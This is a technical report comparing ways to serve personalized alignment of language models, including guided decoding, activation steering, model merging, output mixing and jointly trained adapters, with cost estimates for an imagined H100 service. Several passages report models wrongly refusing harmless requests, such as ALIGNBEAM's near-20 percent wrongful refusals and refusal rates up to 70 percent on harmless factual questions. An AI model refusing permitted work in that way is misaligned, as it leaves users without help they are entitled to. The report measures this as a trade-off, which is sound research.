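A larger guide can give worse results. When Luo and Chen swapped in guides of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters at the same power, the reasoning became almost 60 percent shorter on one maths competition and accuracy fell by at least 20 points. A provider that changes its guide therefore has to recalibrate the power, or a setting that users already know will have a different effect.

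ALIGNBEAM, from Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), is far slower. It uses a 3-billion-parameter guide to restore refusals in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, some of which had lost them through training on medicine, finance or maths. The guide usually influences only the first six tokens of a response. ALIGNBEAM prepares three of these openings, the main model completes each one, and a small judge model picks the safest response.

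At its default setting, ALIGNBEAM took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the unguided model. On Llama-3.1-8B, an answer took 16.9 seconds instead of 3.3. The guide's size can't explain this slowdown. About 69 percent of the time went to finishing the three answers and 30 percent to the guided opening. The opening is only a handful of tokens, so its large share of the time suggests inefficient code. A lighter version with one answer and three guided tokens took about twice as long as the unguided model and kept roughly 80 percent of the safety gain.

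ALIGNBEAM's weight setting also gave poor control over refusals. The default weight raised the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38 to 92 percent on average across five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmful requests levelled off at a weight of 0.5, and wrongful refusals on one set of harmless requests stayed near 20 percent at every weight. Chawla and colleagues conclude that this limit comes from how the guide itself classifies borderline requests. Lowering the weight doesn't make the guide better at distinguishing dangerous questions from ones that merely sound dangerous.

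### Memory, batching and speculative decoding

A guide has to be in GPU memory with its own KV cache. On the ideal H100 from the start of the report, a 1-billion-parameter guide takes up 2 gigabytes and adds 0.6 milliseconds to the 4.8 that the 8-billion-parameter model needs for each step. The added time is spent reading the guide's weights, and one read serves every user in the batch.

A small guide model can increase the cache much more than the arithmetic. In DoubtLess, each layer of the small model stores as many bytes per token as a layer of the large one. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, and its two readings need separate caches, so it adds 56 layers of cache to the 64 of Qwen3-32B. By that count, the guide makes the cache 88 percent larger while adding 4 percent to the arithmetic. Luo and Chen timed one problem at a time, when cache size hardly matters. On a busy server where the cache limits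 the batch size, the guide could nearly halve the number of users served at once.

GenARM and PARM both batch well across users with different tradeoffs. GenARM lets these users share every model in the batch because it applies their weights only after the models have run. With PARM, the server must also apply each user's 4 by 4 blocks inside the guide, but this takes little work compared with loading a private adapter.

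Guidance also works well with prefix caching. Like CARD's personal vector, it doesn't change the base model's keys and values, so all users of the writing app could use one cached copy of its 5,000 shared tokens. PARM loses some of this advantage because its preference vector changes the guide's keys and values, so the guide has to process the shared tokens again for each new vector. This takes about 10 milliseconds for a 1-billion-parameter guide, compared with 80 milliseconds for a private adapter on the 8-billion-parameter model.

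The guide and the base model normally need the same vocabulary, because the formula multiplies their probabilities for the same token. ALIGNBEAM avoids this requirement by converting the guide's 50 most likely tokens into text and then into the base model's tokens. When the two models come from different families, about 12 percent of those tokens have no single equivalent.

Guided decoding also interferes with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so each reading of the large model's weights can produce more than one token. With guidance, the server has to check the proposals against the guided probabilities. GenARM and PARM guides can score several proposed tokens in one pass because they are language models. Transfer-Q would need trial continuations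 at every proposed position, which would take far more time than speculative decoding saves.

Even a compatible guide makes the drafts less useful. If a draft model exactly reproduced the base model's probabilities in the essay example, the server would accept all of its proposals when there was no guidance. It would accept 64 percent with 80 percent of the weight on bluntness, and 76 percent with 80 percent on tact. Speculative decoding helps users less as their choices move further from the base model's probabilities, unless the provider also guides the draft model. Luo and Chen mention speculative decoding but didn't test the combination.

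### When better reward models don't give better answers

This work is wasted if the guide doesn't make answers suit the user. Researchers usually judge a personal reward model by its accuracy, which is how often it rates a user's preferred reply above the rejected one. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) checked whether more accurate models also guide generation better. They trained several kinds of personal reward model and used most of them to guide base models as ARGS does.

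They first measured how often the combined score of the base model and the reward model still ranked the preferred reply higher. This accuracy under guidance was only loosely related to the reward model's accuracy on its own. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures rank the methods in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was between 0.08 and 0.31 for preferences about summaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 for PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people around the world. One method, LoRE, reached about 81 percent accuracy under guidance on summaries, compared with 62 to 65 percent for the base models. On PRISM, none of the personal reward models was as accurate as a general one trained on everybody's ratings.

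Ranking two existing replies is easier than writing a new one, so Rezk and colleagues also built a generation test called Pref-LaMP. A model reads the abstract of a research paper and writes a title, and ROUGE-1 compares it with the title the researcher chose. A provider can put eight of the researcher's earlier examples in the prompt instead of using a reward model, picking them at random or for their relevance. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

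| Base model | No personalization | General reward model | Best personal reward model | Random examples | Relevant examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

For models with at least 3 billion parameters, examples in the prompt beat every reward-guided method, even when the examples were random. Reward guidance had a slight advantage on smaller models, but personalization contributed almost nothing to that advantage. At every size, the best personal reward model was within 0.03 points of the general one.

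Reward-model accuracy did not help predict which methods would write the best titles. Its correlation with ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every model size. Rezk and colleagues also show how earlier work could have missed this. A reward model's ratings of titles it guided mostly measure how well the generator satisfies that reward model. GenARM's reward model rated the titles it guided above unguided ones at least 99.8 percent of the time, even though the guided titles were slightly further from the researchers' own titles on the largest base model.

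The generation test is narrow. A title leaves little room to be blunt, cautious or tactful, and ROUGE-1 measures only word overlap. The rejected title in each training pair came from a different paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could score well by matching titles to abstracts, without learning anything about the researcher. That may be why the general reward model reached 85 percent accuracy. The guide models had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the base models had at most 7 billion. Most of the guidance used ARGS, which also did badly in Xu and colleagues' comparison, although GenARM did no better here.

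The test also provides little evidence about preference vectors. It measured whether a reward model can learn one person's taste from about 50 comparisons, whereas in PARM the provider defines the aims and the user chooses their weights. A guide for harmlessness can learn from thousands of examples, so it doesn't have the same shortage of data.

A second comparison also favours prompts. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) picks the three labels that best explain a user's past choices on a similar question, from a list of 42 such as "direct" and "empathetic", and adds them to the prompt. Finding the labels took 5 percent of the total inference time. The paper compares this method with Drift, which mixes in scores from small models. On PRISM, across three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, EXACT picked the user's preferred reply 66 to 67 percent of the time and Drift 56 to 61 percent.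 When an AI judge compared each method's summaries with the base model's, EXACT's win rate was 3 to 12 points higher than Drift's. Each sample had only ten users, but the result agrees with what Rezk and colleagues found on different tasks.

Models don't always follow prompts. Asking two other model families, EXAONE and Granite, to reason briefly cut their reasoning by 8 and 14 percent, while DoubtLess cut it by 25 and 40 percent. In Chawla and colleagues' tests, a safety prompt lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a base model without instruction tuning, from 16.9 to 14.3 percent. Guided decoding makes most sense in cases like these, where the provider can define the aim clearly and the model doesn't follow prompts asking for it. For learning an individual's taste, examples in the prompt have worked better so far.

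### Activation steering

A provider can avoid running a guide by changing the base model's internal state directly. As a model processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. Activation steering adds a fixed list, the steering vector, at one of the layers:

$$h'=h+\sum_k w_k d_k$$

Here h is the internal state, d_k is the direction for value k, and w_k is the user's weight on that value. To find a direction, a researcher runs the model on many questions with a prompt that stresses the value, runs it again with a neutral prompt, and averages the difference in its internal state. This takes some computation in advance but no training.

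Serving the result takes almost no extra computation. The server combines the directions once for each user and then, if the internal state has 4,096 numbers, makes 4,096 additions per token. An 8-billion-parameter model does about 4 million times as many operations for each token. Each direction takes up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and all users share the same directions. Different users' requests can run in the same batch, because the server only has to add a different vector to each one.

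Steering changes the keys and values in all the layers above it, so steering the writing app's shared instructions would prevent users with different settings from sharing a prefix cache for them. Luo and Chen's steering baseline avoids this by starting at the last token of the prompt.

In that baseline, steering Qwen3-32B toward brevity with a fixed vector shortened its reasoning by 5 percent, compared with 31 percent for DoubtLess. Unlike a steering vector, which pushes the same way at every token, a guide adjusts to the text so far and can discourage another round of checking once the model has an answer.

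### When steering one value moves the others

Adding several directions at once causes another problem, because the directions overlap. Prompts that stress different values tend to move the internal state in similar ways, perhaps because they all make the model more opinionated. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured this overlap for four values from debates about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. On an 8-billion-parameter model, it was 0.70 to 0.85, where 0 means the directions are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

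Suppose the directions for accuracy and social justice have an overlap of 0.7. A push of 1 toward accuracy then also moves the model 0.7 toward social justice. To cancel this, Pan and colleagues put all the overlaps in a matrix G and multiply the user's weights by its inverse. To move the model 1 toward accuracy alone, the server adds 1.96 times the accuracy direction and subtracts 1.37 times the social justice direction. The model then moves 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 toward accuracy and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 toward social justice. The server calculates this once for each preference vector, so it adds no computation per token.

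Pan and colleagues steered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model toward one of four values at a time to test whether its answers changed as intended. An AI judge compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the one that emphasized a given value more. If steering had no effect, the judge would pick the steered answer 50 percent of the time. The net effect is this percentage for the intended value minus the average for the other three.

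| Steering | Intended value | Other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | +5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | +14.0 points |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, mostly by reducing emphasis on the other values. In one case, a tenant asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. When Pan and colleagues steered toward accuracy without the correction, the model's answer relied on arguments about cost savings and property values. With the correction, the answer was to check the attic and walls, take photos as evidence and measure the insulation's rating. The net effect ranged from 23 points for social justice to 3 for future generations. Steering toward future generations left that value slightly below 50 percent.

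Overlap gets worse as a provider adds more values. With eight or ten values, uncorrected steering had a net effect of about −3.5 points, so the other values gained more than the intended one. Corrected steering kept the net effect positive, at +9.0 and +6.7 points respectively. Without correction, a settings page with ten sliders could easily strengthen other values more than the one the user chose to increase.

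The effects were much smaller on larger models. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the same method had a net effect of 3.4 points with the correction and 1.0 without it. The best alternative way of finding directions reached 6.0. Different AI judges agreed on the averages but only moderately on individual answers. The main tests put all the weight on one value, which is a simpler request than most users would make.

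Plain instructions are a strong alternative here too. Telling the 3-billion-parameter model to emphasize the intended value had a net effect of 16.9 points, which isn't significantly different from the 14.0 for corrected steering. Using both, with the steering strength readjusted, gave 27.7. Since adding a vector to a prompt takes so little extra compute, a provider could let users describe a preference in words and use steering to make it stronger or weaker.

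## Model fusion: merged weights and mixed outputs

Model fusion combines several complete models, each trained for one aim, by merging their weights or mixing their outputs according to the user's preference vector. Neither method requires more training when the user chooses a new tradeoff.

### Merging

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of a model for each aim and then averaged the copies:

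$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Here θ_i is the full list of weights in the model for aim i, and λ_i is that model's share of the merge, which providers would usually set to the user's weight α_i. If a model weight is 0.20 in the helpfulness model and 0.40 in the harmlessness model, an even split makes it 0.30 in the merged model. The merged model is no bigger than each original model, so each token takes one forward pass regardless of the number of aims.

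It is a little surprising that this works, since a neural network's output is not a simple sum of its weights. The copies have to start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to it during training. Rame and colleagues assume that the merged model then scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores.

The test used LLaMA-7B, with one reward model that scored summaries for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Merging two models gave a tradeoff curve similar in shape to the one from separate training runs at many weightings. On a measure where lower is better, the scores for news articles were 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training. For Reddit posts, they were 1.176 and 1.186.

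In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) merged models to combine styles. They trained six models in three opposed pairs: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one from each pair, so the six models cover eight combinations. With ten pairs, 20 models would cover 1,024 combinations.

Jang and colleagues compared merging with a single model that was trained on all eight combinations and reads the user's choices from the prompt. Excluding ties, GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 53 percent of comparisons, but human judges preferred them in only 44 percent. Merging was easier to extend to new styles. Adding "sassy" and "sarcastic" required training two more models, while the single model had to be retrained on 16 combinations. GPT-4 then preferred the merged models 59 percent of the time.

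### Output mixing

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method that Shi and colleagues propose, keeps the models separate and multiplies their probabilities for each possible next token:

$$p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha_i}$$

This formula resembles the one for guided decoding but has no separate factor for the base model, because each specialist π_i already includes the base model's probabilities, multiplied by an exponential of its own reward. The user's weights sum to one, so raising each specialist to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives the base model's probabilities times an exponential of the weighted sum of the rewards. For whole replies and perfectly trained specialists, this product is the exact solution of the combined objective. Applied token by token, it is an approximation, as in guided decoding.

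Suppose a blunt model and a tactful model are predicting the next word of an essay critique. The blunt model gives "weak" a probability of 60 percent, "unclear" 30 percent and "promising" 10 percent, while the tactful model gives them 10, 30 and 60 percent. If we average the models' log probabilities with 80 percent of the weight on the blunt model, then renormalize, "weak" leads with 49 percent. With an even split, "unclear" leads with 38 percent, although neither model ranks it first.

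The server needs every model's probabilities before it can choose a token, so k models require k forward passes per token. On the ideal H100, three separate 8-billion-parameter models take up 48 gigabytes, and reading their weights takes 14 milliseconds per step, compared with 4.8 for one model. Each conversation also needs three KV caches.

Shi and colleagues suggest storing the specialists as adapters on one base model, which saves most of the memory needed for weights. The server can then enter each request in the batch three times, once per adapter, and read the base weights once for all three. But each request still takes up three places in the batch, so the chip reaches its arithmetic limit at about 98 users instead of 295.

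Duplicating only one layer of a model saves storage but not much computation. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) note that mixing a model's predictions from before and after alignment training roughly doubles decoding time and memory. They instead copy only the bottom layer and train the copy. The outputs of the original layer and the copy both pass through the remaining layers, and the server mixes the two resulting predictions. The remaining layers need only one set of weights, but the design enlarges the KV cache and lowers throughput.

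The extra computation can improve the answers. When models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were combined with equal weights, MOD's overall reward was 12.8 percent higher than that of merging. Retraining for each weighting still did better than MOD when the aims were harmlessness and humour.

Mixing outputs also works with models of different sizes if they share a vocabulary, whereas merging weights requires models with the same architecture and starting point. Shi and colleagues mixed the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter coding model and two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and one for general quality. With 75 percent of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a programming test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models on its own.

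### Merged models and shared batches

Merging needs only a single forward pass, but it limits batching. Two users who choose 60 and 70 percent helpfulness need different merged models, so their requests can't share a batch.

If users choose weights in steps of 0.1, the number of settings is the number of ways to divide ten tenths among k aims:

$$\binom{10+k-1}{k-1}$$

| Aims | Settings | Full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits |
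|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.18 TB |
| 3 | 66 | 1.06 TB |
| 5 | 1,001 | 16 TB |

The 66 copies would fill more than thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s, not counting the memory needed for conversations. The provider could merge on demand instead of storing every copy, but it would then have to rewrite 16 gigabytes of weights each time the setting changed. Full merging makes more sense when a business picks one setting for an app with many users, because they can all share one merged model.

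To support individual choices, the provider can train the specialists as adapters and leave them unmerged. The server then computes a weighted sum of the adapters, as in LINEUP, but takes the weights from the user's preference vector instead of a routing rule. All users share the same k adapters and differ only in their k weights. Three rank-16 adapters add about 2.3 percent to the multiplications in a 4,096 by 4,096 layer. Users with different settings can share a batch, and a batch of 256 users still needs only three adapters.

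With merging, as with private adapters, the writing app would need a separate 655-megabyte prefix cache of its shared instructions for each setting in use. Caches for all 66 settings would take 43 gigabytes. Output mixing could serve every setting with three caches, about 2 gigabytes in total, because the user's weights don't affect what happens inside the specialists. However, mixing needs three times as much cache as merging for each user's own conversation.

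### When averaging weights fails

If two models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their weights gives the same result as mixing their outputs. Differences in earlier layers pass through nonlinear calculations, so the two methods can give different results.

Shi and colleagues give an example in which merging fails completely. Attention depends on the product of a query and a key, which stays the same if both change sign. Two models could therefore behave identically while having opposite signs in their query and key matrices. Averaging those matrices gives zero, so the merged layer would attend equally to every earlier token. Such a mismatch is unlikely when both models are fine-tuned from the same starting point.

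They also prove that, under the usual penalty for drifting from the base model, sometimes no average of the specialists' weights gives the best model for a user's tradeoff. Even when a suitable average exists, the specialists' shares in it may differ from the weights the user chose, so a slider at 30 percent might need λ at 0.5. Rame and colleagues allow for this by trying many values of λ on sample requests and keeping the one that works best. A provider could do this once for each slider position.

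Large weights outside the 0 to 1 range are even riskier. With a weight of 5 on one aim and −4 on the other, a merged model repeated a single word, while output mixing still produced coherent text.

### Adding and subtracting models

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, merge models by adding differences to a base model instead of averaging. Their "preference vectors" are differences between whole sets of model weights, so "difference vector" is a clearer name here. For each aim, they train one model on the usual human comparisons and another on the same comparisons with the labels swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives the direction for that aim:

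$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_i\eta_i\,(\theta_i^{+}-\theta_i^{-})$$

θ_i⁺ is the model trained toward aim i, θ_i⁻ is the model trained away from it, and η_i sets the strength. Two aims require four training runs. The strengths need not sum to one, so a user can raise both.

Training the opposite model as well improved the results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method scored 3.25 for harmlessness and 2.00 for helpfulness, compared with 1.27 and 1.45 using only the θ_i⁺ models. Liang and colleagues also varied both strengths from −1 to 1, and the scores changed smoothly.

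Compared with a Rewarded Soups baseline on the same model, the difference vectors gave more helpful but less harmless answers. The model refused 10 percent of harmless factual questions with the difference vectors and 19 percent with the baseline. Training on eight H100s took 4 hours, compared with 31 hours for the baseline. Much of the difference in these results probably comes from the training method, since the difference vectors used DPO and the baseline used reinforcement learning. When Liang and colleagues built difference vectors with reinforcement learning, refusals rose to 70 percent.

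Adding more aims caused some interference. The table gives scores for Llama-3.2-3B after Liang and colleagues added vectors for supportive counselling and honesty. Higher scores are better, but each column has its own scale.

| Vectors added | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
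| Those two and counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Those two and honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

Using all four vectors together improved every score over the base model. But adding the counselling vector to the first two lowered honesty below its starting point. A user who wanted a more supportive assistant would also have made it less honest, without changing the honesty setting.

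### Which pairs of aims need a setting

Some of these techniques are unnecessary if one model can improve both aims. Tsoi and Dönmez tried to predict when this is possible, using seven pairs of aims, each including helpfulness. They used MODPO, a version of DPO that trains a separate model for each weighting of two aims.

Before training, they measured how often two aims favour different replies (the conflict rate) and whether a starting model's more helpful answers also score better on the second aim (the correlation). They trained on the verbosity pair twice, once toward longer answers and once toward shorter ones, so the table has eight rows.

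| Aim paired with helpfulness | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights that improved both | Same, with repetition controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
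| Instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The first five rows use HelpSteer's human ratings, and the last three use GPT-4's ratings from a second dataset, UltraFeedback. The last column counts any rise in both average scores. The column before it is Tsoi and Dönmez's own count, which seems to leave out very small gains. This explains part of the change for complexity.

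The measurements predicted the results fairly well on HelpSteer, but on UltraFeedback they suggested that the aims were compatible, and the second aim got worse at every weight. The trained models' answers had also become longer and more repetitive. The starting model for UltraFeedback wrote 234 words on average, and 48 percent of its answers repeated a four-word sequence. Some of the trained models averaged more than 900 words, with repetition in over 95 percent of answers.

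Tsoi and Dönmez then regenerated the answers with the same models, penalizing repeated words and blocking repeated four-token sequences. Answers became about half as long. The HelpSteer scores barely changed, but both scores for the UltraFeedback pairs rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Honesty and instruction-following now improved together with helpfulness at every weight, though honesty gained less than 0.02 and truthfulness still fell.

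GPT-4's ratings follow length more closely than the human ratings do, which may have trained the models to write too much. It's unclear whether the new answers were better, because the same reward model scored both versions and might score repetitive text lower. Either way, a provider could easily mistake rambling for a conflict between honesty and helpfulness, then build a slider that users don't need. The results come from 7-billion-parameter models with one training run per setting, so small differences deserve little weight.

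### Filling the gaps between trained models

When aims conflict, a provider can train models at a few weightings and reuse them for the settings in between. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained models with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the weight on helpfulness, then used them to try to match models trained directly at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent.

One method gives the user the nearest trained model, while the other merges the adapters of the two neighbouring models. The table shows the average difference between each method's scores and those from direct training. Across the six trained models, the helpfulness score ranged from −2.2 to 8.5 and the harm score from −2.4 to 13.2.

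| Method | Gap in helpfulness | Gap in harm | No clear difference from direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 2 of 10 comparisons |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 1 of 8 comparisons |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 5 of 10 comparisons |

The average gaps leave out the 50 percent setting because the three-model set already includes a model trained there. At that setting, merging had gaps of only 0.05 and 0.15. Merging was better overall, but the test put nearest-model selection at a disadvantage because every target lay exactly halfway between two of the six trained weights. A user who wanted a 38 percent weight would be much closer to the model trained at 40 percent.

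Merging did worst on helpfulness at 90 percent, where it scored 6.81 and direct training scored 4.75. This may be due more to direct training than to merging. The model trained directly at 90 percent was less helpful than the one trained at 80 percent, despite the greater weight on helpfulness, but this could be chance because each setting had only one run. A user who asked for 90 percent helpfulness might well prefer the merged model, whose harm score was only slightly worse, at 12.42 against 11.97.

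Nearest-model selection is also simpler to serve. If the writing app assigns each user to the nearest of six adapters, it needs at most six caches of its shared instructions, or 3.9 gigabytes. A finer slider gives users more choice, but each extra blend uses more cache memory.

### Training one model for many weightings

Specialists trained separately were not trained to work together when merged. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training one model to handle many weightings. During training, the preference vector both conditions the model and sets the weight of each reward. The model can receive the vector as text in its prompt or through its parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the parameter version as injecting the reward weights into the attention layers.

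LambdaMix, from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, combines this kind of training with the weighted sum of adapters described above. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software chooses a preference vector and mixes one adapter per aim accordingly.
2. The mixed model writes eight replies to each prompt.
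3. Reward models or automatic checks score every reply on every aim, and the software puts the scores on a common scale.
4. The software weights the scores by the same preference vector and updates the adapters to favour the better replies.

Each adapter therefore learns from replies that the adapters produced together. On Qwen3.5-9B, moving the slider from one end to the other changed average helpfulness by 1.93 points. When Karouzos and Aletras varied the reward weights but always generated replies with an even mixture, the range shrank to 0.14 points. When they varied the mixture but kept the reward weights even, it was 0.12. The slider has a useful range only if training matches the mixture to the reward weights.

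LambdaMix had a higher hypervolume than the merging methods and the prompt version of *Conditional Language Policy* on all four base models. This held for the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness and for the tradeoff between maths accuracy and following format instructions. HoE, which routes requests among separately trained adapters, did better than LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B. Karouzos and Aletras didn't test the parameter version of *Conditional Language Policy*, which is closer to their method. Every test had only two aims.

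Individual answers can also depart from the average trend. When asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the model with no weight on helpfulness refused, with an even split it explained false scarcity, and with full weight on helpfulness it described misleading price comparisons. The harmlessness scores were 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8 respectively, so the even split scored worst.

Training and storage for Qwen3.5-9B compare as follows, where "specialists" means five models trained at fixed weights.

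| Method | Training runs | Replies generated in training | Adapter parameters stored | Settings available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| Merging two specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| HoE | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

At 16 bits per parameter, LambdaMix's two adapters take up 26 megabytes, so storage hardly matters when choosing between it and the prompt version, and caching matters more. In these tests, the prompt version used one adapter for everybody and stated the weights at the end of the request, so users with different settings could share a cache of the opening instructions. LambdaMix needs a separate cache for each setting, but its slider has a far larger effect than the prompt version's weights, which changed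 helpfulness by only 0.30 points across their range.

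## The methods compared on one workload

The published timings come from different models, chips and tasks, so comparing them directly would be misleading. An imaginary service makes a fairer comparison. It works as follows:

- The base model has 8 billion parameters at 16 bits and runs on the ideal H100 from the start of the report, at a rent of 2 dollars an hour.
- A million users each send ten requests a day, spread evenly, which makes 116 requests a second.
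- Each request contains a 200-token question and gets a 300-token answer. A written profile, where the method uses one, adds 500 tokens.
- The chip handles 256 requests at once, all from different users.
- Users can weight three aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.
- A guide model has 1 billion parameters and needs a quarter as much KV cache per token as the base model.

One decode step takes as long as reading the weights or doing the arithmetic, whichever is longer, plus the time to read the KV caches. Without customization, a step takes 4.8 milliseconds for the weights and 3.5 for the caches, or 8.3 in total. Each answer uses 12.9 milliseconds of GPU time, including 3.2 for prefill, and a million answers cost about 7 dollars. The user waits about 2.5 seconds for the full answer because the chip is generating 255 others at the same time.

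### What each method adds

All the figures in this table are calculations, although the adapter sizes come from published experiments. Storage covers everything except the base model.

| Method | Setup | Storage | Extra arithmetic per token | Extra wait for first token | Batching | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | Users write text | 2 GB | 1.6% | 8.1 ms | Shared, with more cache per request | Any aim, but only in words |
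| Weights in the prompt | One training run | 6 MB | Under 0.1% | 0.3 ms | Shared | Any weights on the trained aims |
| Private adapters | A million training runs | 8.4 TB | 0.05% | 0.2 ms from main memory | 256 different adapters | Whatever the user's history reveals |
| Shared bank with personal codes | One joint training run, ten short steps per user | 0.7 GB | 0.1% | Time to choose adapters | At most 32 adapters | Whatever the user's history reveals |
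| One 1B guide | One training run | 2 GB | 12.5% | 0.4 ms | Shared | Any weights on the trained aims |
| Three 1B guides | Three training runs | 6 GB | 37.5% | 1.2 ms | Shared | Any weights, followed less closely |
| Activation steering | Averaging internal states | 6 MB | Almost none | None | Shared | Any weights, but a weak effect at this size |
| Weighted adapters | One joint training run | 46 MB | 0.2% | Almost none | Three adapters for everyone | Any weights on the trained aims |
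| Fully merged copies | Three training runs | 1.1 TB | None | None once loaded | A separate batch per setting | 66 settings |
| Output mixing | Three training runs | 46 MB | 200% | 6.5 ms | Three places per request | Any weights on the trained aims |

The 8.4-terabyte figure is based on the size of the adapter that Sui and colleagues measured on Llama-2-7B. The same design would take about 6.8 terabytes on the 8-billion-parameter model used here, because its value matrices are smaller. With the shared bank, the history summaries that the system uses to choose adapters take up the most space, at 512 megabytes. The bank itself takes up 151 megabytes, and the users' eight-number codes take up 16.

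Extra arithmetic is a poor guide to the running cost. The next table converts everything into GPU time, again by calculation.

| Method | Extra GPU time per answer | Extra rent per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Under 0.01 ms | Under 1 cent |
| Weighted adapters | 0.01 ms | 1 cent |
| Shared bank with personal codes | 0.05 ms | 3 cents |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.6 ms | 31 cents |
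| Private adapters | 0.75 ms | 42 cents |
| One 1B guide | 2.1 ms | 1.20 dollars |
| Three 1B guides | 6.4 ms | 3.50 dollars |
| Written profile | 14 ms | 7.80 dollars |
| Output mixing | 24 ms | 13 dollars |
| Fully merged copies | At least 108 ms | At least 60 dollars |

The written profile adds only 1.6 percent to the arithmetic for each token but more than doubles the GPU time for an answer. Of the 14 milliseconds it adds, 8 come from prefill and the rest from rereading the profile's cache, which lengthens each decoding step from 8.3 to 13.3 milliseconds. If the user picks a popular preset instead, prefix caching can remove the prefill work, reducing the added time to about 6 milliseconds.

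Fully merged copies are expensive because the provider must keep 66 models in memory for very little traffic. The uncustomized service needs about one and a half ideal chips on average, while the merged copies need at least 14 just to hold the weights. With a hundred times as many requests, each copy could fill its own batches, and most of the extra expense would disappear.

Private adapters look cheap in this table because it leaves out training. Each answer uses about 13 milliseconds less GPU time with an adapter than with a written profile. The fastest OPPU training run took 7 seconds per user, so it would take about 530 answers to recover that time, or 53 days at ten requests a day. For the slowest task, at 7 minutes per user, it would take almost nine years. (This ignores the difference between the GPUs used for training and the ideal H100.)

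### Where real systems differ from the ideal chip

When Li and colleagues tested LoRazor on a real H100, the standard software with eight adapters took more than four times as long per step as the ideal chip does without customization. With 128 adapters it was slower still, which would add another 52 milliseconds of GPU time to a 300-token answer, compared with the 0.75 milliseconds in the table for 256 adapters. On that software, a written profile therefore takes less GPU time than a private adapter, though it takes far more on the ideal chip.

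The slowdown also lengthens the wait for the first token, because requests start to queue. The 0.2 milliseconds for loading an adapter would add little to that wait. In a test with 128 adapters on a 3-billion-parameter model, the standard software completed only about 51 requests a second, while LoRazor kept up with 125. At 100 requests a second, 90 percent of LoRazor's requests got their first token within about 55 milliseconds.

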